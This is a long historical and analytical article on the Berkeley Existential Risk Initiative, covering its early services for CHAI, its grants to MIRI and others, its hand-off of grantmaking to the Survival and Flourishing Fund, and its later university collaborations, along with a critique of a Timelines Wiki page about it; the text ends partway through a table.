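# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative from 2017 to 2026, and the Timelines Wiki page on its history

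## What BERI is and what the Timelines Wiki page records

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US public charity that gives free practical help to university researchers who work on existential risk. It is not part of any university, despite its name. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded it in 2017, and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* entry.

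An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. In a definition quoted in the *Timeline of existential risk* on Issa Rice's Timelines Wiki, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute describes one form of that loss, in which a catastrophe kills so many people that the survivors cannot rebuild society to present living standards. Many kinds of disaster could fit, but BERI began with AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. In a grant proposal to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of such work now called Coefficient Giving, BERI (2017) explained that it started there because its leaders had experience in the field.

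BERI's first main partner was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), computer scientist Stuart Russell's research group at UC Berkeley. BERI gave some of its first grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, became BERI's largest named donor.

### Why a research group with money may still be stuck

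When an academic group wins a grant, its university usually holds the money, and university staff spend it on the group's behalf under the university's rules. If a group at the University of Bristol wants a freelance programmer for a month, the university's *Paying Project Partners* guidance requires someone to first set the freelancer up as a supplier in the finance system. The university then pays against a purchase order and an invoice. Bristol acknowledges that this is not always quick and that late payment can damage relationships within a project team.

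Other institutions have different procedures but similar delays. Under Boston University's *Research Related Payments* rules, if a payments office decides that a consultant counts as an employee, the department has to hire them through human resources. For small engagements, the department can choose a paper process with fewer steps or an electronic one that requires the consultant to deal with the university's central systems. Cyclotron Road, a programme for science entrepreneurs at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tells its members to allow at least three weeks for a consultant's contract. The consultant may not start work until the laboratory's procurement staff have issued a purchase order.

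None of these rules comes from CHAI's own department. A three-week delay matters little in a research project that lasts for years, but it is a problem when a job is short or urgent. In *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, Bernath, posting as sawyer (2022), gave the example of hiring a research assistant for one month at two days' notice. Three weeks of procurement would use up most of that month. Bernath's other examples included paying contractors abroad, paying for monthly software subscriptions and buying from a supplier that the university does not support.

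As an outside charity, BERI can spend money for researchers without going through the university's purchasing queue. A donor gives money to BERI, the researchers tell BERI what they need, and BERI hires the person or buys the equipment for them to use. In 2017 Critch, advised by others, first vetted each task for its likely impact and its "replaceability", roughly whether the work would get done without BERI. BERI then gave people small trial jobs, typically for two months, before offering them anything larger, and it budgeted for several trials per role. A university that put every candidate through procurement would have to repeat the paperwork each time.

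Besides speed, BERI cited a difference in incentives. Academic careers depend on written research, so a doctoral student gains little from tidying a software package for public release, while a contractor who hopes to work in industry can show the finished product to an employer. Without a contractor, the student either loses research time or leaves the job undone.

BERI avoids the queue and a layer of internal rules, but it too is subject to employment and tax law and has to decide for itself who is a contractor and who is an employee. It attributed its quick decisions in 2017 to being small, so growth could in principle reduce this advantage. Much of the evidence also comes from BERI itself. Its July 2023 call for applications, *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*, offered help that would be "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels", such as equipment,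 food and an Uber account for travel. Open Philanthropy used the same phrase when it recommended $70,000 for BERI's work with universities. This shows that Open Philanthropy accepted BERI's account, which is weaker evidence than if it had checked the account.

Bernath thought it unlikely that existential risk researchers run into more bureaucracy than those who study global poverty or animal welfare. Peter Wildeford, a researcher who replied to the post, suggested instead that BERI had its niche because effective altruists concerned with the long-term future had built sizeable groups inside universities, such as the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, while those working on other causes mostly had not.

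### Operational support, grantmaking and fiscal sponsorship

The help described so far is operational support: hiring, purchasing, travel, events and payments. BERI calls it a collaboration when it provides this support to an academic group under a standing arrangement and the group stays part of its university. Grantmaking, by contrast, means choosing organisations or people to fund and giving them money to spend themselves. For example, a grantmaker would give MIRI money to hire a programmer, whereas BERI can hire a programmer itself and lend the programmer's time to CHAI.

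Grantmaking and operations support call for different skills. Both involve choosing which organisations to help, but a grantmaker mostly leaves them alone after funding them, while an operations team must keep answering their requests, run a payroll and find people who can do the work.

Fiscal sponsorship is a third arrangement, for a project that has no charitable status of its own. An established charity receives money for the project, employs its staff and handles compliance. The Biodiversity Heritage Library's *What is fiscal sponsorship and why has BHL adopted it?* explains that the sponsor does not fund the project, which still has to raise its own money. A CHAI researcher without BERI would still have a university employer and payroll, whereas a sponsored project without its sponsor might have no legal means of employing anyone.

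BERI has done all three at different times, and the amount of money spent on each may not reflect the work involved. A large grant may take only one decision and one transfer, while a much smaller sum spent on operational support may cover a year of work by several people.

### The Timelines Wiki page

*Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* is a table of dated events from BERI's first fifteen months, published on Timelines Wiki, which Issa Rice manages. Judging by the references, Rice wrote the initial version in early February 2018, since all but two were retrieved on 8 or 9 February (the other two were retrieved on 12 April). Rice (2018) covered BERI's first partner in the same February week, in *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, so the BERI page looks like one of a batch.

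Some of the work on such timelines was paid. Vipul Naik paid people to write Wikipedia articles until March 2017, when a controversy among Wikipedia's editors ended the experiment. Naik writes in *Sponsored Wikipedia editing* that some of the activity then moved to Rice's wiki, with some funding. In Naik's public ledger, *Contract work (all tasks) for Vipul Naik*, payments due for creating Wikipedia pages fell from $11,404 in 2016 to $1,578 in 2017 and then to nothing. Payments for creating timeline pages began in 2017, at $7,866, and reached $13,531 in 2018, the highest figure for any year.

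The same ledger lists only $510 for updating timeline pages in 2018. These sums show that Naik's money that year went overwhelmingly to new pages. They cover timelines on every subject, so they don't show what the BERI page cost or prove why work on it stopped.

The BERI page has 22 dated entries, from 7 January 2017 to 7 April 2018. Rice classed eleven of them as financial, four as technical, three as philosophy and two as legal, and left two without a type. Three of the financial entries concern money coming in to BERI. The other eight concern grants it made or grant programmes it announced, and the grants with stated amounts total $1.375 million. A summary table above the entries has one row for 2017, headed "Founding and growth", but no row for the five entries from 2018.

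Rice relied mainly on BERI's own material for evidence. Thirteen of the page's 23 references are to BERI's blog, reports or website, and two more are to Critch's personal blog. Only a few are from funders or from an organisation that BERI funded. Rice acknowledged this in a note on the page and regretted that BERI had little outside coverage.

### Checking the page against other records

Where outside records exist, the page's entries mostly match them, though the dates need care. The first donation listed came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of charitable money whose manager chooses the grants. Rice entered it under 20 April 2017, when a post on the Effective Altruism Forum announced it. The fund's *March 2017* (2017) record gives the same amount, $14,838.02, but a payout date of 21 March. Rice's wording is accurate, since the entry describes the announcement and the footnote quotes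 the fund's own report, but a reader who skims the date column will think BERI received its first outside money a month later than it did.

The table's dates are also inconsistent. It lists Open Philanthropy's grant of $403,890 under July 2017, but the funder's web page that Rice cites is dated 15 December. So the table dates one grant by its announcement and the next by the month of its award. The funders' records are a better source for working out how quickly BERI's funding grew.

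The evidence for the first entry is even weaker. Rice suggests that BERI "possibly" bought its web domain around 7 January 2017, based on an "Updated Date" in a registration record. That date changes when an owner renews or edits a registration, so it does not prove a purchase. The first event with firm evidence is BERI's incorporation in February 2017, which BERI confirmed in its proposal to Open Philanthropy.

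Tallinn first appears on the Timelines Wiki page in an entry for December 2017, as the donor of about $5 million. But MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) thanks both BERI and Tallinn for a grant of $100,000, and Rice lists the same amount under September as a grant from BERI alone. The newsletter suggests that Tallinn backed BERI's grantmaking from the start, or close to it.

A more serious omission is BERI's main purpose. In 2017 BERI described its work as administrative, logistical, technical "and occasionally financial" support for researchers, and it had already supplied CHAI with an event coordinator and a web developer. Neither appears in the 22 entries, which mention CHAI only once, in the stated purpose of Open Philanthropy's grant.

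This is probably because grants leave more public records than operational support does. A grant produces an announcement with a date, a recipient and a sum. BERI meant to keep its records of operational support private: the requests it received, its reasons for accepting or refusing them, the hours its contractors worked and how satisfied the researchers were. It would share these with funders in confidence but not post them on its website. Even a careful chronicler working from public posts would therefore find many grants and few services.

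The imbalance also affects later readers. A bibliography entry for Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* includes an AI-generated abstract that describes BERI's early initiatives as having "primarily involved granting funds". That is a fair description of where most of the recorded money went, but it is wrong about what Critch set BERI up to do.

The page also leaves out people, such as Kyle Scott. FHI (2017) announced in its third-quarter report that Scott was moving to BERI, and called him one of two departing staff members who were core to its operational success. Because BERI is a charity that provides operational support, his arrival arguably mattered more than some of the small grants Rice included.

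The entry for January 2018 records the incorporation of the BERI Support Fund, a separate body that was supposed to bring more oversight to grantmaking, and Rice added "(how?)". The references include BERI's own web page about the fund, which evidently did not answer the question. The question mattered because the page also records that BERI's grants programme awarded $800,000 that month to the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. This was by far the largest grant in the table.

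Under the heading for what the timeline still lacked, Rice wrote that "most public information should be covered". That was a reasonable estimate in early 2018, despite Scott's move, because BERI was a year old and had published little, but it no longer holds. The timeline omits *BERI seeking new collaborators*, which in May 2020 invited more research groups to apply for BERI's help and reported that BERI had already provided over $1 million of support to groups at UC Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. It also omits the donor list on BERI's *Transparency* page, updated in July 2025, and the annual reports for 2020 to 2023 and several years of audited accounts that the page links to.

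The page also doesn't warn readers that its entries stop. *Timeline of AI safety* (Rice, 2017), a larger timeline, states that its focused coverage ran until November 2022. Without a similar notice, a newcomer to the BERI page could wrongly conclude that BERI closed in 2018 or that it kept making grants as before. The missing entries reflect how the wiki was maintained; the companion page on CHAI, also by Rice, ends in April 2018 as well.

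The Timelines Wiki page therefore does not cover BERI's later university collaborations or explain why BERI gave up most of its grantmaking in favour of them. BERI's earliest published annual report is for 2020. Evidence for the two years between the end of the page's coverage and that report has to come from BERI's blog posts, its tax filings and its funders' records.

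## 2017 to early 2018: services for CHAI and grants to MIRI and others

Critch launched BERI while on leave from MIRI, and was helping to launch CHAI at the same time, according to Rice's CHAI timeline. Critch asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $50,000. The fund's manager sent $14,838, which was all the money the fund had, and the EA Giving Group and a personal charitable account supplied the rest. The manager thought the idea made sense, knew Critch and believed he could carry it out. The manager also expected to know within a year or two how helpful BERI had been, and admitted to not checking much whether someone else would have funded it. That was a reasonable basis for a small first grant, but the grant is better evidence of Critch's standing with funders than of demand for BERI's services.

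### The plan and the budget

When BERI applied to Open Philanthropy later in 2017, it had about $50,000: roughly $30,000 in cash, nearly $15,000 in pledges, and a $5,000 loan due the same year. Critch ran the charity as a volunteer, with a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors. He had a full-time research job and wanted to spend at most one day a week on BERI, so the plan included a part-time deputy director who might eventually replace him.

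BERI ranked the roles it wanted to fill for CHAI and usually planned a two-month trial before hiring. The top priority was a machine learning engineer, who would prepare CHAI's software for public release, reproduce published AI results and turn theoretical algorithms into working code. The lower-ranked roles were a generalist for odd jobs such as finding ergonomic desks, an event coordinator, a typesetter, a Python programmer and an illustrator. BERI could move money between these roles as CHAI's needs changed.

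The budget covered a year and a half and included $162,490 for core operations and $241,400 for CHAI contractors, a total of $403,890. BERI also described $245,810 of optional extra work for CHAI or other researchers. Open Philanthropy granted exactly $403,890 in July 2017, so it funded the core operations and the CHAI contractors but not the optional work. About 40% of the grant was for running BERI. That is a high share for overhead, but the core staff of a charity like this do much of the useful work, since they find and pay the contractors and deal with the researchers.

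BERI wanted the money up front because it could not promise contractors a year's work without it. CHAI itself was not short of money. Open Philanthropy had awarded it $5.6 million in August 2016, as Rice notes, and the budget for CHAI's contractors was only about 4% of that. Open Philanthropy said it funded BERI because it had the impression that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend flexibly on support services. It valued BERI to the extent that BERI could provide those services to CHAI, and thought it plausible that other academic groups would benefit later, but did not mention grantmaking.

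### The first jobs for CHAI

CHAI held its first annual workshop on Friday 5 and Saturday 6 May 2017. It had arranged the event at short notice and partly outside office hours, when university staff could not help with the setup. BERI hired an event coordinator, Roxanne Heston, to handle the setup. Gianna Kone, an administrator for Russell, wrote in a testimonial for BERI's proposal that Heston "was able to be there when nobody else could be".

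The other early job was CHAI's website. Smitha Milli, who was about to start a PhD at Berkeley, had built and maintained the site. BERI lent CHAI a professional web developer, who needed almost no supervision and usually completed emailed requests from Milli or a colleague the same day. Milli said this was much faster than when she did the work herself and left her more attention for AI safety. The arrangement was a stopgap while CHAI tried to hire its own web contractor through the university.

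BERI chose these testimonials to win a grant, and they came from people who had received free help, so they are not a fair sample. They are still more useful than general praise, because Kone and Milli each described what would have happened otherwise. They said that without BERI, the workshop would have had no university staff to set it up, and a future AI researcher would have kept fixing web pages. A third testimonial, from Andrew Snyder-Beattie of FHI, only expressed hope that Oxford might benefit later. Oxford had benefited in a small way by December 2017, when FHI credited BERI with helping to organise an AI safety lunch at NIPS, a large machine learning conference in California.

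BERI said it was too new to predict results and would mostly respond to needs as they arose. It proposed to judge itself by whether researchers felt satisfied and supported. It also planned to ask researchers for figures, such as the hours BERI had saved them or the number of interruptions it had prevented, for private records it would share with funders.

Hours saved is a sensible measure, but researchers would be estimating it themselves, with no record of how long the work would have taken them. Satisfaction is an even weaker measure, because researchers who pay nothing for a service may be pleased with it even if it costs more than it is worth. Their satisfaction also shows only that the help was useful to them, not that their research reduces existential risk. BERI partly conceded this when it called satisfaction a useful proxy "to the extent that we trust our choice of collaborators".

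### Grantmaking arrives

On 25 September 2017, about two months after Open Philanthropy's award, BERI announced a grants programme and its first two grants, $100,000 each to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. The two grants totalled four times what BERI had reported having when it applied to Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy's grant was for staff and for CHAI. The money must therefore have come from another source, probably Tallinn.

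The programme grew quickly. In November BERI approved $20,000 for a conference on AI, ethics and society run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). On 1 December it announced an experimental programme of computing grants, though Timelines Wiki lists no awards under it up to April 2018. Later that month Tallinn gave BERI about $5 million, more than twelve times Open Philanthropy's grant.

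Tallinn gave this money specifically for BERI's grants programme. In the same month BERI received two unrestricted gifts of $100,000, one anonymous and one from the Casey and Family Foundation, which it could have spent on payroll or on another web developer for CHAI. So within a year of its founding, BERI had far more money for grants to other organisations than for the service Critch had set it up to provide. It isn't clear whether Critch sought the grant money or Tallinn offered it.

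According to its tax filing, BERI took in $8,278,780 in 2017 and spent $668,662. The donations with published amounts, including the $50,000 that Critch first asked for, add up to roughly $5.65 million, which leaves about $2.6 million unexplained. Tallinn may have given that too, which would fit the EA Forum entry on BERI, which lists more than $7 million in total donations from him by July 2022. But another donor could have supplied some or all of the $2.6 million.

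The filing also allows a rough estimate of BERI's spending on services. The grants that Timelines Wiki lists for 2017 come to $470,000. If BERI counted all of them as spending in that year, they made up 70% of the total and left about $199,000 for staff, contractors, events and everything else. BERI had not yet used much of Tallinn's $5 million, and at the end of December it held $7.6 million, over eleven times its spending for the year.

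BERI continued to provide services. In the month of Tallinn's gift, it commissioned Michael Keenan to adapt a Google Docs add-on that converts documents to Markdown, a plain-text format that some blogs require. BERI had described small technical tasks of this sort to Open Philanthropy.

### Adding up the grants

Timelines Wiki lists nine grants with stated amounts up to April 2018. It might count some grants to two of the recipients twice, so the total is unreliable until those entries are checked.

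MIRI has two entries for $100,000 each, in September and December 2017. These are almost certainly separate grants, rather than one grant announced in the autumn and paid at the end of the year. MIRI thanked BERI for the first $100,000 in its October newsletter. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) lists $100,000 from BERI, which it misnames the "Berkeley Existential Risk Institute", among the large donations MIRI received in December.

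The Future of Life Institute has two entries, $100,000 in September and $50,000 in October. These also look like separate grants, because the amounts differ and Rice took them from different BERI posts, one announcing the grants programme and the other an activity update for October. Here, though, the evidence comes only from BERI. If the $50,000 were part of the earlier grant, the total below would fall by less than 4%.

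| Recipient | Grants | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Applied Rationality | $100,000 (December 2017), $800,000 (January 2018), $100,000 (February or March 2018) | $1,000,000 | 73% |
| MIRI | $100,000 (September 2017), $100,000 (December 2017) | $200,000 | 15% |
| Future of Life Institute | $100,000 (September 2017), $50,000 (October 2017) | $150,000 | 11% |
| AAAI | $20,000 (November 2017), $5,000 (February or March 2018) | $25,000 | 2% |
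| All recipients | Nine grants | $1,375,000 | |

The $800,000 grant alone makes up 58% of the money. BERI gave it as general support, to help the Center for Applied Rationality buy a permanent venue. BERI's grant to the centre in February or March was for LessWrong 2.0, a new version of an online forum about reasoning and AI. Most of BERI's early grant money therefore went to a building and a website for the community around AI safety research, with comparatively little going to research organisations. This may well have helped researchers meet and exchange ideas, but its effect on existential risk is harder to trace than the effect of an engineer working on CHAI's code.

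BERI gave money to MIRI, which could hire whomever it liked, and provided contractors to CHAI, which had to hire through a university. MIRI received $200,000, close to the $241,400 budgeted for CHAI's contractors. BERI had to make two decisions about MIRI, while the CHAI work required it to fill at least six roles, some of them after several trials.

Critch's replaceability test for requests for help can also be applied to grants. MIRI raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors in its December fundraiser, twice its highest target of $1.25 million, and BERI's $100,000 was 4% of the total. MIRI could probably have carried out its hiring plans without BERI's grant. BERI could not have been certain of this when it gave, because the largest donation, $763,970 in the cryptocurrency Ethereum from Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, arrived near the end. MIRI also said that extra money would let it hire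 faster and pay more. Still, several hundred other people were giving money to MIRI, while nobody else was available to set up CHAI's workshop. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits BERI with $1,101,000 in all, most of which must have come after April 2018.

### Critch on deserving trust

In February 2017, before BERI had any money to give away, Critch argued in a blog post, *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem*, that it can be rational to honour someone's trust even when they can no longer observe or punish a betrayal.

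The argument starts from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A player can take box A alone or both box A and box B. Box B holds $1,000. Box A holds $1,000,000 if a predictor foresaw yesterday that the player would take only box A, and otherwise it is empty. The money is already in place when the player chooses, so taking both boxes seems to add $1,000. Yet if the predictor is accurate, players who take both boxes leave with $1,000, while those who take only box A leave with $1,000,000.

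The predictor doesn't have to be very good. Suppose it reads the player perfectly 10% of the time and guesses at random the other 90%. Being the kind of person who takes only box A then adds 10% of $1,000,000, or $100,000, to the player's expected winnings. The player gives up the $1,000 in box B, so they come out $99,000 ahead on average. Being that kind of person raises expected winnings as long as the chance of a perfect reading is above one in a thousand.

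Critch claimed that people who offer someone an opportunity are in the predictor's position. Before making the offer, they had some chance of working out whether the person would exploit it, so someone who has already benefited from their trust should still act as they would have hoped. Philosophers who favour taking both boxes object that a choice made today cannot change what was put in the box yesterday. Critch replied that the player can't be sure the boxes are real, because the predictor may still be imagining the scene to decide what to put in them.

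The comparison suits a charity's early donors quite well. The manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, for example, gave money partly because of a personal judgement that Critch would do what he said. The comparison suits people less well if they were affected by BERI's grants but never had a choice about trusting Critch, because they haven't made any prediction about him.

In *Deserving Trust, II*, published in May 2017, Critch widened the idea to cover them. He traced it to his father, who had kept every promise he made, and distinguished deserving trust from having a good reputation. He was disappointed when colleagues took him to mean that they should avoid looking bad. He also found it unacceptable to write disingenuous grant applications, which he said was common among academics. He expected his work to have "fairly broad-sweeping consequences" and wanted to deserve the implicit trust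 of the societies and institutions that had made it possible.

On 19 October 2017, less than four weeks after BERI announced its grants programme, Critch brought these ideas into BERI's policy. According to Timelines Wiki, he published a post on BERI's blog about growth, ethics and responsiveness, and its ethics section referred to both of his essays. The post's title also mentioned oversight. The timing suggests that BERI was thinking about its power over funding before Tallinn's $5 million arrived, which is to its credit. But Critch's essays describe a standard that people apply to themselves, and a donor or rejected applicant cannot check whether a grantmaker has asked the right questions in private.

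An outside check would have been useful, because the people involved were close to one another. BERI made both of its 2017 grants to MIRI while its head, Critch, was apparently still on leave from MIRI. In March 2018 he became the first research scientist at CHAI, BERI's main partner, and he continued to advise MIRI. None of this is evidence of a bad grant. In a field this small, the people who knew enough to judge MIRI's work had often worked there. Relying on expert insiders was also part of BERI's method. In its tax filing for 2017, BERI said that it took on "ethical and legal responsibility" for projects and that the researchers it worked with determined which projects mattered.

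With the BERI Support Fund of January 2018, BERI tried to oversee grants more formally, but the public entries do not show whether the fund reviewed the $800,000 that BERI granted to the Center for Applied Rationality that month. BERI closed the fund in 2022, according to its tax filing for that year.

### The Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative

On 7 April 2018 BERI announced another venture, the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative (BAXCI). Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality, which was by then BERI's largest grant recipient, joined BERI as a volunteer to manage it. Timelines Wiki points out that the announcement included no specific plans for what BAXCI would do. This differed greatly from the previous year's proposal, in which researchers came to BERI with particular gaps to fill.

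BAXCI still had money left four years later. BERI reported in its 2022 tax filing that it had granted the remainder to another organisation, which it did not name, for a similar programme. The filing lists only two grants to US organisations that year. One was $20,996 for "Survival and Flourishing", which fits BERI's separate statement that it had passed on what was left of its grants programme. BAXCI's money probably went into the other, a grant of $70,125 to the Center for Applied Rationality for Lightcone Infrastructure, the team that runs LessWrong.

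## 2018 to 2022: the end of grantmaking and the growth of university collaborations

In June 2018, two months after announcing BAXCI, BERI extended its grantmaking to individuals. Just over a year later, it announced that it would stop passing Jaan Tallinn's money to organisations. From 2020, it openly invited university researchers to apply for its practical help.

### A competition for individuals

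BERI designed its "Project Grants" for people who would need less supervision than a contractor. Applicants could live in any country and ask for up to $300,000 a year, scaled by the share of their time the project would take. They could take up to half of that scaled maximum as salary. Someone who worked one day a week could receive up to $60,000 a year, including up to $30,000 in salary.

An anonymous committee of at least three people would rank the applications and fund them from the top down, within a budget of $750,000. BERI promised that at least 21% of the committee would come from outside BERI, so a committee of three would need only one outside member. Anonymity protects assessors from lobbying, but it also prevents applicants from learning whether an assessor is a close colleague of a rival applicant, which was a real possibility in such a small field.

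BERI received 55 applications and made 18 awards of between $1,900 and $150,000, according to Grantable's *Project Grants Program*, a listing for grant seekers. The awards totaled $799,465, about 7% over budget. The committee spent roughly 77 hours reviewing the applications, or 84 minutes each.

After making the 18 awards, BERI planned to assign an investigator to each project. It could require repayment if a grantee made no strong effort and learned little from failing. One reader of the announcement worried that the possibility of having to repay the money after 6 or 12 months would leave people too insecure to take on valuable projects. BERI replied that it was unlikely to ask for repayment and offered nervous grantees monthly or quarterly check-ins.

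Some rules made these grants similar to operational support. A grantee could leave part of the money with BERI, which would use it to reimburse expenses or pay contractors helping with the project. If the grantee worked for a university or public charity, BERI gave up all intellectual property to that employer so that the grantee and employer could agree more easily on reduced hours.

Applications closed on 30 June. BERI planned to notify the first winners by 31 August and give them about four weeks to settle terms with their employers, so this is probably the competition BERI later dated to autumn 2018.

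### The hand-off to the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Critch was still assessing organisations in December 2018, when he asked readers of the EA Forum for information about three possible grantees. In August 2019, *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking* (Griffes, 2019) reported on the forum that BERI planned to give up its role in distributing Tallinn's money to charities and pass that role to "one or more other teams and/or processes that are separate from BERI". Critch, who had been instrumental in making the grants, would oversee the transfer and probably continue to advise Tallinn independently. BERI understood that Tallinn would keep funding work on existential risk through other bodies.

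BERI still made individual grants tied to one of its collaborations, and it had not decided whether to ask Tallinn to fund another open competition like the one in 2018.

The main successor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), appeared within two weeks and was inviting applications from charities by 9 September 2019. Someone helping to distribute the money wrote in *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th* (2019) that SFF was taking over a significant part of BERI's grantmaking and planned to give away $1 million to $2 million.

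The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) traces its initial funding to a grant of about $2 million from BERI's Organizational Grants Program, which Tallinn had financed. In January 2020, SFF announced another grant round of $0.8 million to $1.5 million. The two rounds together could have cost up to $3.5 million, so BERI's grant was enough to start SFF but probably not to sustain it for long.

Critch had a large part in the grantmaking both before and after this transfer. He founded BERI and made its grants, then established SFF with Tallinn's support and helped develop its method of evaluating applications. When a reader asked in 2019 whether academics could apply to SFF, someone put the question to Critch, who said it seemed fine.

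Critch's position became more delicate once BERI itself began receiving money through SFF. BERI had received more than $1.6 million this way by July 2022, according to the EA Forum entry, and Critch is still its volunteer president. SFF now leaves its recommendations to a regularly changing group of independent assessors. Bernath has said that taking part in SFF's evaluations would have been a major conflict of interest and never happened. These safeguards help prevent favouritism in particular decisions, but Critch, as BERI's founder, still helped design the process that judged BERI's applications.

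### Bernath takes over

Sawyer Bernath joined BERI at about the time of the hand-off. *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director*, published in July 2022, puts the date three years earlier, which means mid-2019 (sawyer, 2022). Accounts differ on when Bernath took charge. *Sawyer Bernath*, a biography on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, lists Bernath as executive director from 2019 to 2024. The EA Forum entry, which Bernath edited, says 2020 and cites "Board and Staff Changes", a post by Critch from that February. Bernath may have joined in another role and taken charge by February 2020, in which case the biography counts from the date of arrival.

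Bernath had previously worked in manufacturing, as head of production at Modular Robotics and then production manager at Research Electro Optics. That was good preparation for purchasing, payroll and hiring, but not obviously for judging research proposals. Critch had planned for a possible successor since 2017, so his departure from daily management does not by itself show a change in BERI's views.

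### Why BERI stopped funding organisations

BERI gave no reason for the hand-off in the passages that Griffes quoted. In 2022, sawyer argued that BERI's services speed up work and also improve morale, because researchers can get on with projects they care about. But a charity could believe this and still make grants, so BERI's reasons for stopping have to be inferred.

BERI gave up grants to charities but kept some grants to individuals, which counts against the most obvious explanation, a shortage of staff time. Critch had indeed wanted to spend no more than a day a week on BERI even before he took a research job at CHAI in 2018, and BERI hired nobody else to its core staff between Bernath's arrival and July 2022. But grants to individuals seem to take more work. SFF would not fund individuals at first, largely because, as one of the people involved understood it, paying them is much more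 complicated logistically and legally than paying charities. If BERI had only wanted to save time, it would have given up the grants to individuals instead.

Conflicts of interest explain more of the decision to hand off grantmaking. As long as BERI distributed Tallinn's money, it might have to judge an organisation that competed with one of its own collaborators, or one where its staff had worked. It also could not easily have asked for a share of that money to pay for its own services. After the hand-off, it could apply to SFF alongside other charities. But removing personal conflicts was probably not BERI's main aim, since it put Critch in charge of the transfer and expected him to go on advising Tallinn.

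Grantmaking and operational support differ in their daily schedules as well as the skills they need. A grant committee can do most of its work in a short burst, as the 77 hours of review in 2018 suggest. Operational support is a steady flow of small tasks. In a BERI post from October 2024, Elizabeth Cooper, then deputy director, counted 80 time entries in two weeks, ranging from one minute to two and a half hours, and estimated that half of the work was unplanned. Critch's interest in grantmaking and Bernath's background in production fit this division. The timing fits too, although BERI might have hired Bernath because it had already decided to concentrate on services.

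Of these explanations, the difference between the jobs best fits what BERI kept. Individual grants to people who work with a collaborating group help that group and use the same payment system as BERI's other services, while grants to unrelated charities do neither. Conflicts of interest probably added to the case for separation, but no statement from BERI or Critch confirms either reason.

### Whether BERI returned to its 2017 plan

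The change seems less dramatic when compared with BERI's original proposal. In 2017 BERI expected to "primarily collaborate with universities" and to give money only occasionally. With extra funding, it hoped to provide office snacks, help with travel bookings, and pay for workshops and visiting researchers. Its April 2021 call for collaborators offered similar everyday help, along with experts to support research. The individual grants it kept in 2019 also resemble the grants for visiting researchers it had proposed in 2017.

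BERI never stopped providing services, so "return" is slightly misleading. It is more accurate to say that BERI dropped grantmaking, a large second activity, and expanded its services. Open Philanthropy supported BERI in January 2019, while BERI was still making grants to organisations. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $705,000 over two years for BERI's work with CHAI, including a year's funding for machine learning researchers whom BERI would hire.

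BERI was slow to change how it described itself. Until July 2022, the EA Forum entry still described it as taking responsibility for important projects, much as its 2017 tax filing had. Bernath then rewrote the entry to say that BERI collaborates with university research groups and gives them free services.

By 2020 BERI had started advertising for applicants instead of waiting for researchers to approach it. It had also expanded beyond AI safety by working with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which studies a wider range of risks. The 2017 plan described the kind of help BERI would give but included no system for finding and choosing among dozens of possible recipients.

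### How a university collaboration works

A new collaboration usually starts with an open call. In May 2020 BERI invited applications from research groups and individual academics working on "long-termist" projects, which aim to benefit people far into the future. With the pandemic disrupting universities, BERI offered to help researchers try new ways of working. It repeated the call in each of the next three years. Individual professors could benefit as well as large centres, and Bernath said in 2022 that BERI had already helped some professors effectively.

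BERI then selects from the applicants whose work fits its mission. In the 2021 call it referred to "winning applicants", so it evidently did not expect to accept everyone.

By July 2023 successful applicants started with a trial, as the title of *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators* indicates. BERI had used trials for contractors since 2017. Trials of whole groups make sense for a charity with very few core staff, because neither side can know in advance how much help a group will want. It may ask for almost nothing, or for more than BERI can handle.

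Once a group has joined, its members bring requests to BERI as needs arise, and BERI's staff hold check-in calls with them. For a small request, BERI buys the item or reimburses the researcher. For a larger one, it may run a hiring round and employ someone to work inside the group. Everyone BERI hired between Bernath's arrival and July 2022 worked inside a group in this way and had no part in running BERI.

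The group pays nothing for this, so the money comes from donors. Some donations support BERI in general. In January 2020, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 to help it establish new collaborations. Other donations fund BERI's work for a particular group, as Open Philanthropy's did for CHAI.

### CHAI's computing cluster

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,126,160 to BERI so that CHAI could have its own cluster, a set of linked computers that share the work of running AI experiments. BERI was to help set up the cluster, buy computing resources and hire a part-time system administrator to help manage it.

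BERI, instead of the university, would place the orders and sign the administrator's contract, so CHAI's researchers could use the machines without handling the money.

The administrator is a small but important part of the plan, because computers fail, software needs updating and users compete for time on the machines. Without one, these problems tend to fall to a doctoral student, as CHAI's website had fallen to Smitha Milli before BERI lent the group a web developer.

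Open Philanthropy had already decided that a cluster was a good use of a million dollars, so BERI only had to buy suitable equipment at a fair price and find a competent administrator. That work is closer to a production manager's than to a grantmaker's.

The grant was nearly three times as large as the one that had paid for BERI's core staff and all its CHAI contractors in 2017, and about as large as the total BERI said it had spent supporting all university groups in its first three years. One purchase like this can greatly increase BERI's spending while helping only one group, so the totals BERI announces are a poor guide to how many researchers it has helped.

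### Beyond Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge

Even so, those totals rose quickly. BERI updated its figure in each call, including *BERI is seeking new collaborators (2022)* (sawyer, 2022).

| Call | Application deadline | Support provided since 2017 | Universities named |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | None given | Over $1 million | UC Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge |
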